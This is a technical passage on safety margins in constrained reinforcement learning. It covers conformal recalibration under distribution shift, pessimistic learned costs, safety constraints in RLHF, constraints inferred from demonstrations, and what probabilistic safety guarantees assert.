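In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) study this loop for vehicles that react to each other. One vehicle keeps a distance from the others' predicted positions, with a conformal margin for prediction error. When it becomes more cautious, the others drive differently, and the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Binny and Dixit therefore recalibrate repeatedly under the latest controller and smooth the changes in the margin. They prove convergence if the sensitivity of behaviour to the margin, multiplied by the sensitivity of the margin to behaviour, is below 1. In the scalar example, this product is 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second.

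In simulation tests of the method, only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle case, while all vehicles used one in the three-vehicle case. A miss is a prediction whose error exceeds the margin.

| Vehicles and target | Calibration | Misses | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at most 15% misses | None | – | 43% | 57% |
| | Once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
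| | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three, at most 10% misses | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three. The shift can therefore make a conformal margin too large or too small, so an engineer can't assume that the margin errs on the safe side. Repeated calibration brought the miss rate much closer to the target, but with three vehicles and no retraining, the rate was still slightly too high and the margins began to change again after further rounds. The miss rate counts individual predictions, whereas the guarantee concerns whole runs, and the share of runs with at least one miss is probably higher.

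### Remedies for the shift

The simplest remedy, as with back-offs, is to freeze the final policy and its margin and test both on new runs. If the margin holds throughout each of 59 runs, we can be 95% confident that it will hold throughout at least 95% of runs. On a real system, however, this test means running a policy that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the margin during operation. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes them as reacting to a shift after it occurs and cites Gibbs and Candès (2021). In the basic version, the method replaces the fixed level $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every step:

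$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next margin. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no further miss is possible until it recovers. Adding up the changes shows that, with $\alpha=0.05$, $\eta=0.01$ and a starting level of 0.05, at most about 5.6% of the first 1,000 steps can be misses, however the data shift.

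This result limits the average miss rate well but is weak for safety. After 900 steps without a miss, $\alpha_t$ has risen to 0.5, and the method then allows 53 misses in a row. A planner also can't use an infinite margin, because no plan would satisfy the constraints. Adaptive margins, like margins learned from real violations, suit comfort limits better than collision limits.

Another approach corrects for the shift in advance by giving more weight to calibration data that resemble the new situation. Each weight is the ratio of the data's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* describes these ratios as hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. If only the policy has changed and both policies choose actions at random, the transition probabilities cancel, and a run's weight is the product of the action-probability ratios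 at each step. But if each ratio is 1.1, the weight after 100 steps is almost 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the calibration.

Robust conformal methods widen the margin to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) argues for them in cases where traffic density or visibility changes between calibration and use. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes one that enlarges the calibrated quantile according to a bound on the shift.

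The simplest version uses the distance $\delta$ introduced earlier, which ranges from 0 to 1. No event's probability can change by more than $\delta$, so the engineer calibrates for a miss rate of $\alpha-\delta$. With 199 errors, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.03$, the margin is the 196th smallest error instead of the 190th. If $\delta$ is 0.05 or more, no finite margin is large enough. In the three-vehicle test, the miss rate rose from a target of 10% to 40%, which implies that $\delta$ was about 0.3 or more, so this method could not have provided a finite margin there.

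## Tightening a cost that is itself learned

Most margins so far allow for errors in predicting the state when the engineer already knows the cost of each state. In many reinforcement learning problems, the algorithm also has to learn the cost from noisy measurements, safety labels or human comparisons. Even a perfectly predicted trajectory can then exceed the budget if the estimated cost is too low.

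### From estimation error to a smaller budget

Suppose the estimated cost $\hat c(x,u)$ is never more than $\varepsilon(x,u)$ away from the true cost. One way to tighten the constraint is to replace $\hat c$ with $\hat c+\varepsilon$ and keep the budget $d$. The other is to keep $\hat c$ and lower the budget by the largest possible error in total cost. If $\varepsilon$ is the same everywhere, that error is at most

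$$\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=5$, the budget falls to 4.

When some states are less familiar than others, adding the width to the cost is better than reducing the budget by the same amount for every policy. Suppose the width is 0.01 in familiar states and 0.2 elsewhere. A policy that stays in familiar states then has a margin of 1, whereas a single reduction for all policies would have to be 20, four times the budget.

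Errors in the transition model need a further margin. Let $\eta$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and learned next-state distributions (the distance from 0 to 1 used earlier), and let costs lie between 0 and $C$. The total future cost from any state then lies between 0 and $C/(1-\gamma)$. Replacing the learned distribution with the true one at a single step changes the expected future cost by at most $\eta C/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up these changes over all steps, with the first one discounted by $\gamma$, gives

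$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty\gamma^t\,\frac{\eta C}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\gamma C\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $C=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, this is 9.9, almost twice the budget of 5. To keep it within half the budget, $\eta$ would have to be about 0.00025. Even with only two equally likely next states, estimating their probabilities with a standard error that small takes about four million observations of a single state-action pair.

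A real system can come close to the bound. Suppose the model predicts zero cost forever, but at each step the real system has a 0.1% chance of entering a state that costs 1 at every later step. Its discounted cost is then about 9.0, compared with a margin of 9.9. If the system instead leaves the costly state after one step, its discounted cost is only 0.1. The worst-case margin over a long horizon is large because it must cover systems that never recover. An engineer who can show that the future costs of any two states differ by at most $D$ may replace $C/(1-\gamma)$ with $D$. For $D=10$, this reduces the margin to about 1.

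### Pessimistic about cost, optimistic about reward

A high cost estimate keeps the learner away from unfamiliar states, so it may never collect the data that would lower the estimate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, counter this with a reward bonus for unfamiliar states and actions. They study systems with $S$ states, a finite number of actions and episodes of $H$ steps, with costs between 0 and 1. Their OptPess-LP algorithm uses the cost

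$$\bar c=\hat c+(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state at that step of an episode, and $Z$ is a logarithmic factor. The 1 covers the error in the cost. The term $HS$ covers the transitions, because each of the $S$ next-state probabilities can be wrong and a wrong next state can add at most $H$ to the total.

The algorithm needs a policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is known to be below the budget $d$. It runs this policy until the policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within budget. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within budget.

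A second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires $c_0$ but not the safe policy itself. It underestimates costs to encourage exploration and lowers the budget by an amount that shrinks over the episodes. This keeps the total violation below a constant, no matter how long learning continues. However, the total sums the differences between expected cost and budget, so episodes under budget can offset episodes over it.

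*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and called its performance "singularly bad" because it kept returning to the safe policy. The formula shows why on one of the paper's test systems, which has three states, two actions, six-step episodes, a budget of 3 and a safe policy that costs 0.6. For a million episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the width is about $97/\sqrt n$, so OptPess-LP must repeat the safe policy for at least 230,000 episodes before trying another. OptPess-PrimalDual does no better in theory, because its formula still lowers the budget by about 7 after a million episodes, even though no episode can cost more than 6.

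DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, uses narrower widths for transitions with little observed randomness. It also plans with the most favourable transition model that the data allow. The pessimistic cost covers the difference between that model and the real system, so all its policies are safe with probability at least $1-5\delta$. In the same example, the condition that lets DOPE leave the safe policy could hold after about 8,000 episodes. Part of this gain comes from the example's deterministic transitions.

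In simulations of this system and a media-streaming task, averaged over 20 runs, DOPE lost less reward than OptPess-LP. Neither algorithm violated the constraint on expected cost, but one without cost pessimism did. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) continues this line of work.

### Costs for states not yet visited

A Gaussian process can estimate the safety of a state the learner has never entered from data on similar states, whereas visit counts give no information about it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use one to explore a map with a simulated rover. Their algorithm enters a state only if, with high probability, the state is safe and has a safe way out. They prove that it explores everything it can safely reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning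 in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also treats the reward as unknown, and assumes that reward and safety both have a bounded norm in their kernels' function spaces.

Both apply the limit to each state separately, so if the transitions are known, cost errors do not add up and each state needs only its own margin $\beta\sigma$. Both require the norm bound, which engineers can rarely derive.

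For larger systems, a neural network called a cost critic estimates the future cost. One way to make it conservative is the upper confidence bound from several networks described at the start, although their spread is not a proven error bound. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add a term for model error instead. They limit the largest cost in a run, because a run with one severe violation can have a low total. They train the critic $V$ towards

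$$(1-\gamma)\,c+\gamma\max\big(c,V(x')\big)+\rho\|w\|,$$

where $x'$ is the next state, $w$ contains the critic's weights apart from one that they exclude, and $\rho$ is the size of the model error to tolerate. For a critic that is linear in its weights, the last term is the worst-case effect of an error of that size.

The term $\rho\|w\|$ re-enters the target through $V(x')$, so it accumulates. If the cost is constant, the estimate exceeds it by $\rho\|w\|/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 when $\rho\|w\|=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The long-horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100, therefore remains even when the constraint limits only a single peak. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the method enforced the constraint in simulations with altered dynamics. The method takes $\rho$ as given, so using it still requires knowing how inaccurate the simulator is.

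### Costs from human comparisons

Some costs have no measuring instrument. To train a language model to avoid harmful answers, developers ask people which of two answers is more harmful and fit a cost model to their choices. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person judges answer $y$ more harmful than $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(y)-C(y'))}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would leave them all unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine where the limit lies.

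Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore also ask people to label each answer as safe or unsafe, and train the cost model to give safe answers negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs. A separate reward model scores helpfulness. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to enforce with neural networks, because it applies to every possible answer. Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

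$$\mathbb E[C(y)]+b\le0.$$

The constant $b$ is a margin, but they set it by hand and do not compute it from the cost model's error.

When costs can be negative, very safe answers can compensate for a very harmful one in the average, a weakness that the non-negative costs above do not have. For example, nine answers with a cost of $-3$ and one with a cost of 20 average $-0.7$.

Over three rounds of training, the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The human labels make this result more convincing than a score from the cost model would be. The improvement came even though the cost model made many errors. A version trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe and ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly.

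### A tightened cost and a held-out test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, replace the hand-set constant with a statistical margin. During training, the language model must satisfy

$$\operatorname{mean}(C)+K\operatorname{std}(C)\le\tau,\qquad K=\frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2\,t_n}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit, $B$ is the number of samples per training step, $n$ is the number of prompts reserved for a final test, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are quantiles of Student's $t$ distribution. Both quantiles are about 1.3 for 90% confidence. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With $B=64$ and $n=4{,}000$, the margin is about 0.69 standard deviations, nearly all of it from the first term.

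The guarantee comes from the final test, in which the trained model answers the reserved prompts and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost, $\operatorname{mean}(C)+t_n\operatorname{std}(C)/\sqrt n$. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model. Selection during training does not bias this test because the prompts were reserved, just as it does not bias back-offs computed from fresh runs. In the example above, the test margin is only 0.02 standard deviations, so a model that meets the training constraint should pass easily.

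By the theorem, the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose average cost is too high. This assumes that average costs are normally distributed and that the prompts in use resemble those in the test. The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of the limit $\tau$, which would be too lenient if $\tau$ were negative.

In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$, every model passed the test and none was unsafe on a large separate data set. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just within the permitted 10%. They were not fully independent, because they used resampled training data. The trials also don't show that the test rejects unsafe models, since none of the models tested was found to be unsafe.

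A second experiment tested five limits from 0 to $-12$, with one run each. Models trained with the tightened cost met all five, while those trained with Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged the new method's more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that the limit $\tau$ may not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the terms that Dai and colleagues use to separate safe from unsafe answers, so nothing in the training places that boundary at zero. The test can establish with high confidence that the average score is below $\tau$, but not that an answer scoring below $\tau$ is harmless.

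Later methods change the form of the constraint or how they enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average cost. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

### When the ranking is right and the average is wrong

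Even with safety labels, a cost model learned from comparisons can have the wrong average. Suppose nine runs of a robot each have a cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 200. The true average is 29, above a budget of 20. A learned cost of $-1$ for each of the nine runs and $+1$ for the tenth ranks and labels all of them correctly, but its average of $-0.8$ appears to satisfy the constraint.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) find this error in simulated navigation tasks. Accidents there tend to lead to further accidents, so a few runs have very high costs, and the Bradley–Terry model underestimates these costs. They correct this with a "dead zone", which pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above a positive number $m$ instead of just above zero. During policy training, they adjust $m$ until the predicted share of unsafe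 runs matches the share that people label unsafe. The table shows the true average cost of the trained policies over five training runs.

| Task | Budget | Trained on the true cost | Bradley–Terry cost | Cost with dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The ordinary learned cost led to overruns of 20% to 35%, and the dead zone removed them. Reward hardly changed on Goal and Button but fell from 4.09 to 3.20 on Push. On Goal and Push, a dead zone of $m=0.1$ was too small in pre-training, and $m=2$ made the policy too cautious. Matching the share of unsafe runs doesn't determine the average cost, because it doesn't measure how bad the unsafe runs are.

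Li and colleagues also tried lowering the budget for the ordinary learned cost. This reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance between reward and safety. They point out that in practice the limit exists only implicitly in people's labels, so an engineer would not know how much to subtract. A confidence width would not be the right amount to subtract, because it measures the error from having too few comparisons and shrinks as comparisons are added, while the bias can remain.

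### Hazards missing from the data

A confidence width also cannot cover a hazard that the cost model cannot represent. Suppose a robot slips on wet floors, but its cost model uses only the distance to obstacles. In 10,000 measurements, 1% come from wet floors and have a cost of 1, while the rest have a cost of 0. The model estimates a cost of 0.01 at every location, with a standard error of 0.001. A policy that drives on wet floors for 100 steps has a predicted cost of 1 and a true cost of 100. If the people labelling the data don't count slipping as a hazard, the estimate is zero, and more data only narrow the confidence width around it.

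Dai and colleagues labeled single answers for 14 predefined categories of harm. An answer that causes any other kind of harm counts as safe, and so does each answer in a conversation that is harmful only as a whole. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training data. This fills gaps in the prompts, but nobody can label a new kind of harm until a category is added for it.

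## Conservative constraints inferred from demonstrations

Demonstrations by careful experts usually contain only safe behaviour, unlike safety labels, which mark some behaviour as harmful. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the constraints those experts followed. In most versions, the learner knows the reward, such as a short travel time, and looks for a constraint that explains why the experts gave up some of it. The constraint is then an estimate, and if it is too loose, even a perfect model and a correct margin will not keep the system safe.

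### Many constraints fit the same behaviour

If every driver detours around a bridge, the bridge may be closed, or the road leading to it, or both. A field that no driver had reason to cross could also be forbidden without changing the demonstrations.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) count the possible unsafe sets on a grid of 25 cells. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, such sets. Any cell that a demonstration visits must be safe. If the demonstrator always takes the safe path with the lowest objective value, any path with a lower value than the demonstrated one must contain at least one unsafe cell. The table shows how many unsafe sets remain possible.

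| Demonstrations | Using visited cells only | Also using cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Paths that score better on the experts' objective than the demonstrations can't distinguish the last three sets, because none of these paths passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt. The objective also limits what a learner can infer. If the experts minimise path length, a straight stretch of path has no shorter alternative, so it reveals nothing about the cells beside it.

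### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the possible constraints by probability. They assume that an expert who obeys a constraint $C$ takes an allowed path $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the path's total reward, $\beta$ describes how consistently experts prefer high rewards, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all allowed paths. A constraint doesn't change the rewards of the demonstrated paths. It can make them more probable only by reducing $Z$, which means forbidding other paths, preferably ones with high rewards. The algorithm has four steps:

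1. Calculate how often experts would use each state, action or feature if there were no unknown constraint.
2. Discard every candidate constraint that some demonstration violates.
3. Add the candidate that forbids the most probable set of paths.
4. Repeat with the new constraint in place, until the next candidate would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted behaviour by less than a threshold.

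Suppose three routes of 1, 2 and 6 km lead to a goal, the reward is minus the length, and $\beta=1$. Unconstrained experts would choose them with probabilities of 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%. If all the demonstrations use the 2 km route, forbidding the 1 km route raises the probability of each demonstration to 98.2% and reduces the divergence from 1.32 to 0.02. Forbidding the 6 km route as well could reduce it by only another 0.02. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their main examples, the algorithm would stop before forbidding the 6 km route, even if that route crosses a minefield. This does no harm while the task stays the same, but a policy trained to make a delivery along that route would use it.

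The method is therefore too permissive wherever the experts had no reason to go. In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal lay to the right. It can also be too strict, since experts may avoid a permitted state by chance. This happened more often with few demonstrations. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly forbade three others.

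Without a stopping rule or a restricted list of candidates, the most likely constraint forbids everything the experts did not do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents an objective that prevents this by penalizing the size of the constraint set. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) use a similar penalty for a neural network that scores each state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). They learned a position limit from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two other robots, which performed as well as the experts. Two simpler methods produced no violations in this test but forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than a robot trained without any constraint.

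A preference for small constraints helps to predict what experts will do, but it is the wrong default for safety because it treats behaviour as permitted when there is no evidence either way.

### States on which every constraint agrees

A more cautious learner keeps all the possible constraints instead of choosing one. Chou and colleagues test each cell by assuming that it is safe. If that assumption rules out every possible unsafe set, the cell must be unsafe. In the 25-cell example, the four demonstrations leave eight cells unvisited. The test proves that six of them are unsafe and leaves the other two undetermined.

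A robot that avoids only the six cells proven unsafe can still enter an unsafe one. To guarantee safety, it must stay in cells that are safe under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. On a plain grid, these are only the visited cells, because marking an unvisited cell as unsafe never contradicts the data.

Knowing the constraint's shape enlarges the region that can be guaranteed safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes the constraint by a set of parameters and counts a state as guaranteed safe only if it is safe for every parameter value consistent with the demonstrations. Suppose the constraint is $x\le\theta$. Experts have reached 0.8 but did not take a path that peaks at 1.1 and scores better on their objective, so that path must be unsafe and $\theta$ lies between 0.8 and 1.1. All states up to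 0.8 are then safe, including those that no expert visited, and states between 0.8 and 1.1 may or may not be. The guarantee fails if the true constraint has a different shape, for instance if there is a second forbidden region below 0.8.

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, learn constraints without assuming a fixed shape. For each time step, their method checks whether the demonstrated path could be optimal without touching an unknown constraint boundary there. If it could not, the path must touch one, and the optimality conditions also give possible directions for the constraint's gradient. A Gaussian process fitted to these points and directions predicts the constraint elsewhere, and a planner looks for a path that satisfies it with a chosen probability. They report accurate constraints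 for a car, a quadrotor and a robot arm. However, the probability depends on the disputed assumption that the true constraint is a random draw from the Gaussian-process prior.

### The convex hull of safe behaviour

The methods so far need to know what the experts were trying to achieve. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, require only that the demonstrations are safe and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features:

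$$c_j(x,u)=a_j^\top\phi(x,u).$$

The weights $a_j$ and the budgets $d_j$ are unknown. Let $\Phi(\pi)$ be the expected discounted feature totals of policy $\pi$. Its expected total cost is then $a_j^\top\Phi(\pi)$.

Suppose the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are safe, and the totals of a new policy $\pi$ are a weighted average of theirs, with weights $\lambda_i\ge0$ that add up to 1. Then for every constraint $j$,

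$$a_j^\top\Phi(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,a_j^\top\Phi(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,d_j=d_j.$$

The new policy is therefore safe, whatever the unknown weights and budgets are. All such averages form the convex hull of the demonstrated totals. Each flat face of the hull defines a linear inequality, which an ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can treat as a cost budget.

For example, let the features be minutes of speeding $s$ and minutes of tailgating $t$ per trip. Three safe drivers have totals of $(0,0)$, $(6,0)$ and $(0,3)$. Their hull is the triangle

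$$s\ge0,\qquad t\ge0,\qquad s+2t\le6.$$

A policy with totals $(2,1)$ is safe because it is an equal mixture of the three demonstrations. A policy with totals $(4,2)$ lies outside the hull, since $4+2\times2=8$ exceeds the limit of 6. The demonstrations fit both the rules $s\le6$ and $t\le3$, which allow this policy, and the rule $s+2t\le6$, which forbids it. Lindner and colleagues prove in general that, for every policy outside the hull, some constraints consistent with the demonstrations forbid it, so without further assumptions no larger set is certain to be safe.

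The hull can exclude obviously harmless behaviour. Without the first driver, it shrinks to the line segment between the other two, which excludes a trip with no speeding and no tailgating. The method does not include the assumption that less speeding is safer, but an engineer who knows this could add the point $(0,0)$ by hand.

The guarantee limits expected totals, so individual runs may still exceed the budget. It also assumes exact totals, while a real driver supplies only a few trips. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, and there are $n$ constraints and $k$ demonstrated policies. By Hoeffding's inequality, no policy in the estimated hull exceeds a budget by more than $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, if each demonstrated policy supplies at least

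$$\frac{\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

runs. For two constraints, three policies, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 960 runs per policy. The published theorem asks for only about 190, because it contains $1-\gamma$ where Hoeffding's inequality gives the square. That is too few in the worst case. If a policy's total cost is 0 in half its runs and 10 in the rest, the average of 190 runs is more than 0.5 too high about 8% of the time.

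### How many demonstrations the hull needs

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on random grids of 100 cells, with limits on how often the policy could visit ten of the cells. The learned policies were consistently safe, and their rewards approached the best safe reward with more demonstrations. In a simulated driving task at an intersection, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards, and these came from optimised policies rather than human drivers. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car waited before the intersection.

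Their theory gives a similar order of magnitude for a simple case. If the true safe set is a rectangle with four corners, about 350 optimal demonstrations are enough for the hull to contain the best policy for a new task with 95% probability, provided all tasks come from the same distribution. Four demonstrations would be enough if each reached a different corner, but tasks drawn at random often lead to the same corner.

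They also compared the hull with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains the demonstrations and here used a penalty in place of a constraint. The resulting policies often violated the constraints, especially on new tasks. For instance, a penalty of 5 for speeding is enough when speeding earns 4, but not when it earns 6 in a new task.

### Constraints with a stated confidence

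The hull grows with new kinds of behaviour, but the engineer cannot set how conservative it is. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the engineer choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

A neural network compares a trajectory with every expert trajectory and returns a Beta distribution for the fraction of people who would judge it safe. The constraint uses a low quantile of this distribution instead of its mean. The distribution's two parameters behave like counts of evidence for and against safety. With two units of evidence for and none against, the mean is 0.75 but the 10% quantile is 0.46. With 28 units for and none against, the mean is 0.97 and the quantile is 0.92. More demonstrations therefore relax the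 constraint. If the resulting policy gets too little reward, the engineer can collect more demonstrations or accept lower confidence.

The main tests used five simulated robots. At 70% confidence, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30% on four of them. Every method tested did badly on the fifth, a pole-balancing task that rewards moving the cart towards the forbidden side. On a walking robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations.

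These violation rates and the confidence level measure different things, although Subramanian and colleagues treat them as agreeing. Suppose the learned constraint is strict enough for seven data sets out of ten, and in the other three the policy violates the true constraint in half its runs. The confidence is 70% and the average violation rate is 15%. If the constraint were slightly too loose for every data set, the violation rate might be only 10%, although the true confidence would be zero. A low violation rate is desirable, but it doesn't confirm the stated confidence, which depends on how well the network has learned its Beta distributions. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee that a policy obeys the true constraint.

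### Missing evidence and error bounds

An inner estimate, such as the hull, resembles a tightened constraint set because both are smaller than the true safe set. In the scalar example, the limit was 1 and a margin of 0.2 kept the nominal state at or below 0.8. If nobody knows the limit and the experts never went above 0.8, the inferred limit is also 0.8. But the gap of 0.2 between the inferred and true limits doesn't allow for any disturbance, so the planner must still subtract its margin and keep the nominal state at or below 0.6.

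The two gaps also respond differently to data. Repeated measurements at one state reduce a Gaussian process's error bound there, but repeating the same safe trip leaves the inner estimate unchanged, except that the feature totals become more accurate. The demonstrations don't show how far the inner estimate is from the true limit. Experts who stay below 0.8 may be close to the limit or far from it. If they kept their own margin for disturbances, the planner allows for the same disturbances twice.

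### Unsafe demonstrations and wrong features

A single unsafe demonstration can make the inferred constraints too permissive. If one driver out of 100 takes the forbidden 1 km route, Scobee and Sastry's method can no longer infer that the route is forbidden, because the constraint would give that demonstration zero probability. In the speeding example, a fourth driver with totals of $(12,0)$ expands the hull to include nine minutes of speeding, even if the true limit is six.

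An engineer who is sure that at most $m$ demonstrations are unsafe can guard against them by accepting only policies that stay inside the hull of the remaining demonstrations, whichever $m$ are removed. At least one choice of $m$ removes every unsafe demonstration, so the proof still applies. This test requires the demonstrations to overlap, and no policy passes it with only the original three drivers and $m=1$.

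Demonstrations that are safe but inefficient don't invalidate the hull. They are more of a problem for methods that treat shorter paths the expert didn't take as unsafe, since the expert may have overlooked a safe one. If a demonstration may cost up to 10% more than the best safe path, only paths that cost less than 91% of it are certain to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues used a similar rule for human drivers in a simulator, assigning lower probabilities of danger to paths that cost nearly as much as the demonstration. This test had the largest errors in their paper.

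Wrong features can make the hull unsafe even if every demonstration is safe. Suppose a robot passes 1 m to the left of an obstacle in one demonstration and 1 m to the right in another, and the only feature is its sideways position relative to the obstacle. The average position is zero, so the hull includes a path straight through the obstacle. The proof doesn't apply because the cost of a collision is not a linear function of position. A feature that counts visits to the obstacle's cell would fix this, since it is zero in both demonstrations and therefore zero everywhere in the hull.

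### Transfer to new dynamics

An inferred constraint can remain valid after a change in the system that makes a copied policy unsafe. Lindner and colleagues learned constraints on grids where 20% of moves were random and then removed the randomness. Policies trained within the hull stayed safe, but the demonstrated policies became unsafe. The hull limits feature totals, and the learner recomputes which policies meet those limits under the new dynamics. The result was the same at the intersection when aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones.

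This works only if the limit doesn't depend on the dynamics. Suppose experts on dry roads always stay at least 20 m from an obstacle while driving at 15 m/s. A car braking at 8 m/s² stops from that speed in about 14 m. On ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs about 56 m, so a policy that keeps only the inferred 20 m will hit the obstacle.

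## What a guarantee built on an estimated bound asserts

A distance limit estimated on dry roads is valid only on dry roads. A guarantee such as "safe with probability 95%" also has conditions, but they are easier to overlook. An engineer who uses it has to know what is random, what is fixed, and how long the guarantee holds.

### What the probability refers to

The probability usually comes from one of three sources, and a 5% chance of failure means something different for each.

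| Random element | What stays fixed | What 5% means |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | The plant, the data and the controller | The same controller fails in one run out of 20 |
| Noise in the training data | The plant | One data set in 20 gives an error bound that is wrong somewhere |
| The unknown function, or its parameters | The data already collected | One in 20 of the plants that the prior and the data leave possible lies outside the bound |

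Koller and colleagues define safety for SafeMPC by

$$P(\text{the constraints hold at every time } t)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Their system has no disturbance, so the probability comes from the noise in the training data. A per-step chance constraint looks similar but is much weaker:

$$P(\text{the constraints hold at time } t)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{for every } t.$$

If each step has a $\delta=1\%$ chance of violating the constraint, a 100-step run has a 63% chance of at least one violation when the steps are independent. If they are dependent, that chance can be anywhere from 1%, when 1% of runs violate the constraint at every step, to 100%, when every run has exactly one violation.

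A guarantee for all time is possible only if the randomness is not redrawn at every step. Suppose Gaussian disturbances cause a violation with a probability of at least 0.01% at each step, whatever happened before. The chance of staying safe for 50,000 steps is then below 1%, and it keeps falling as the system runs longer. Such a system can have a guarantee only for a fixed period.

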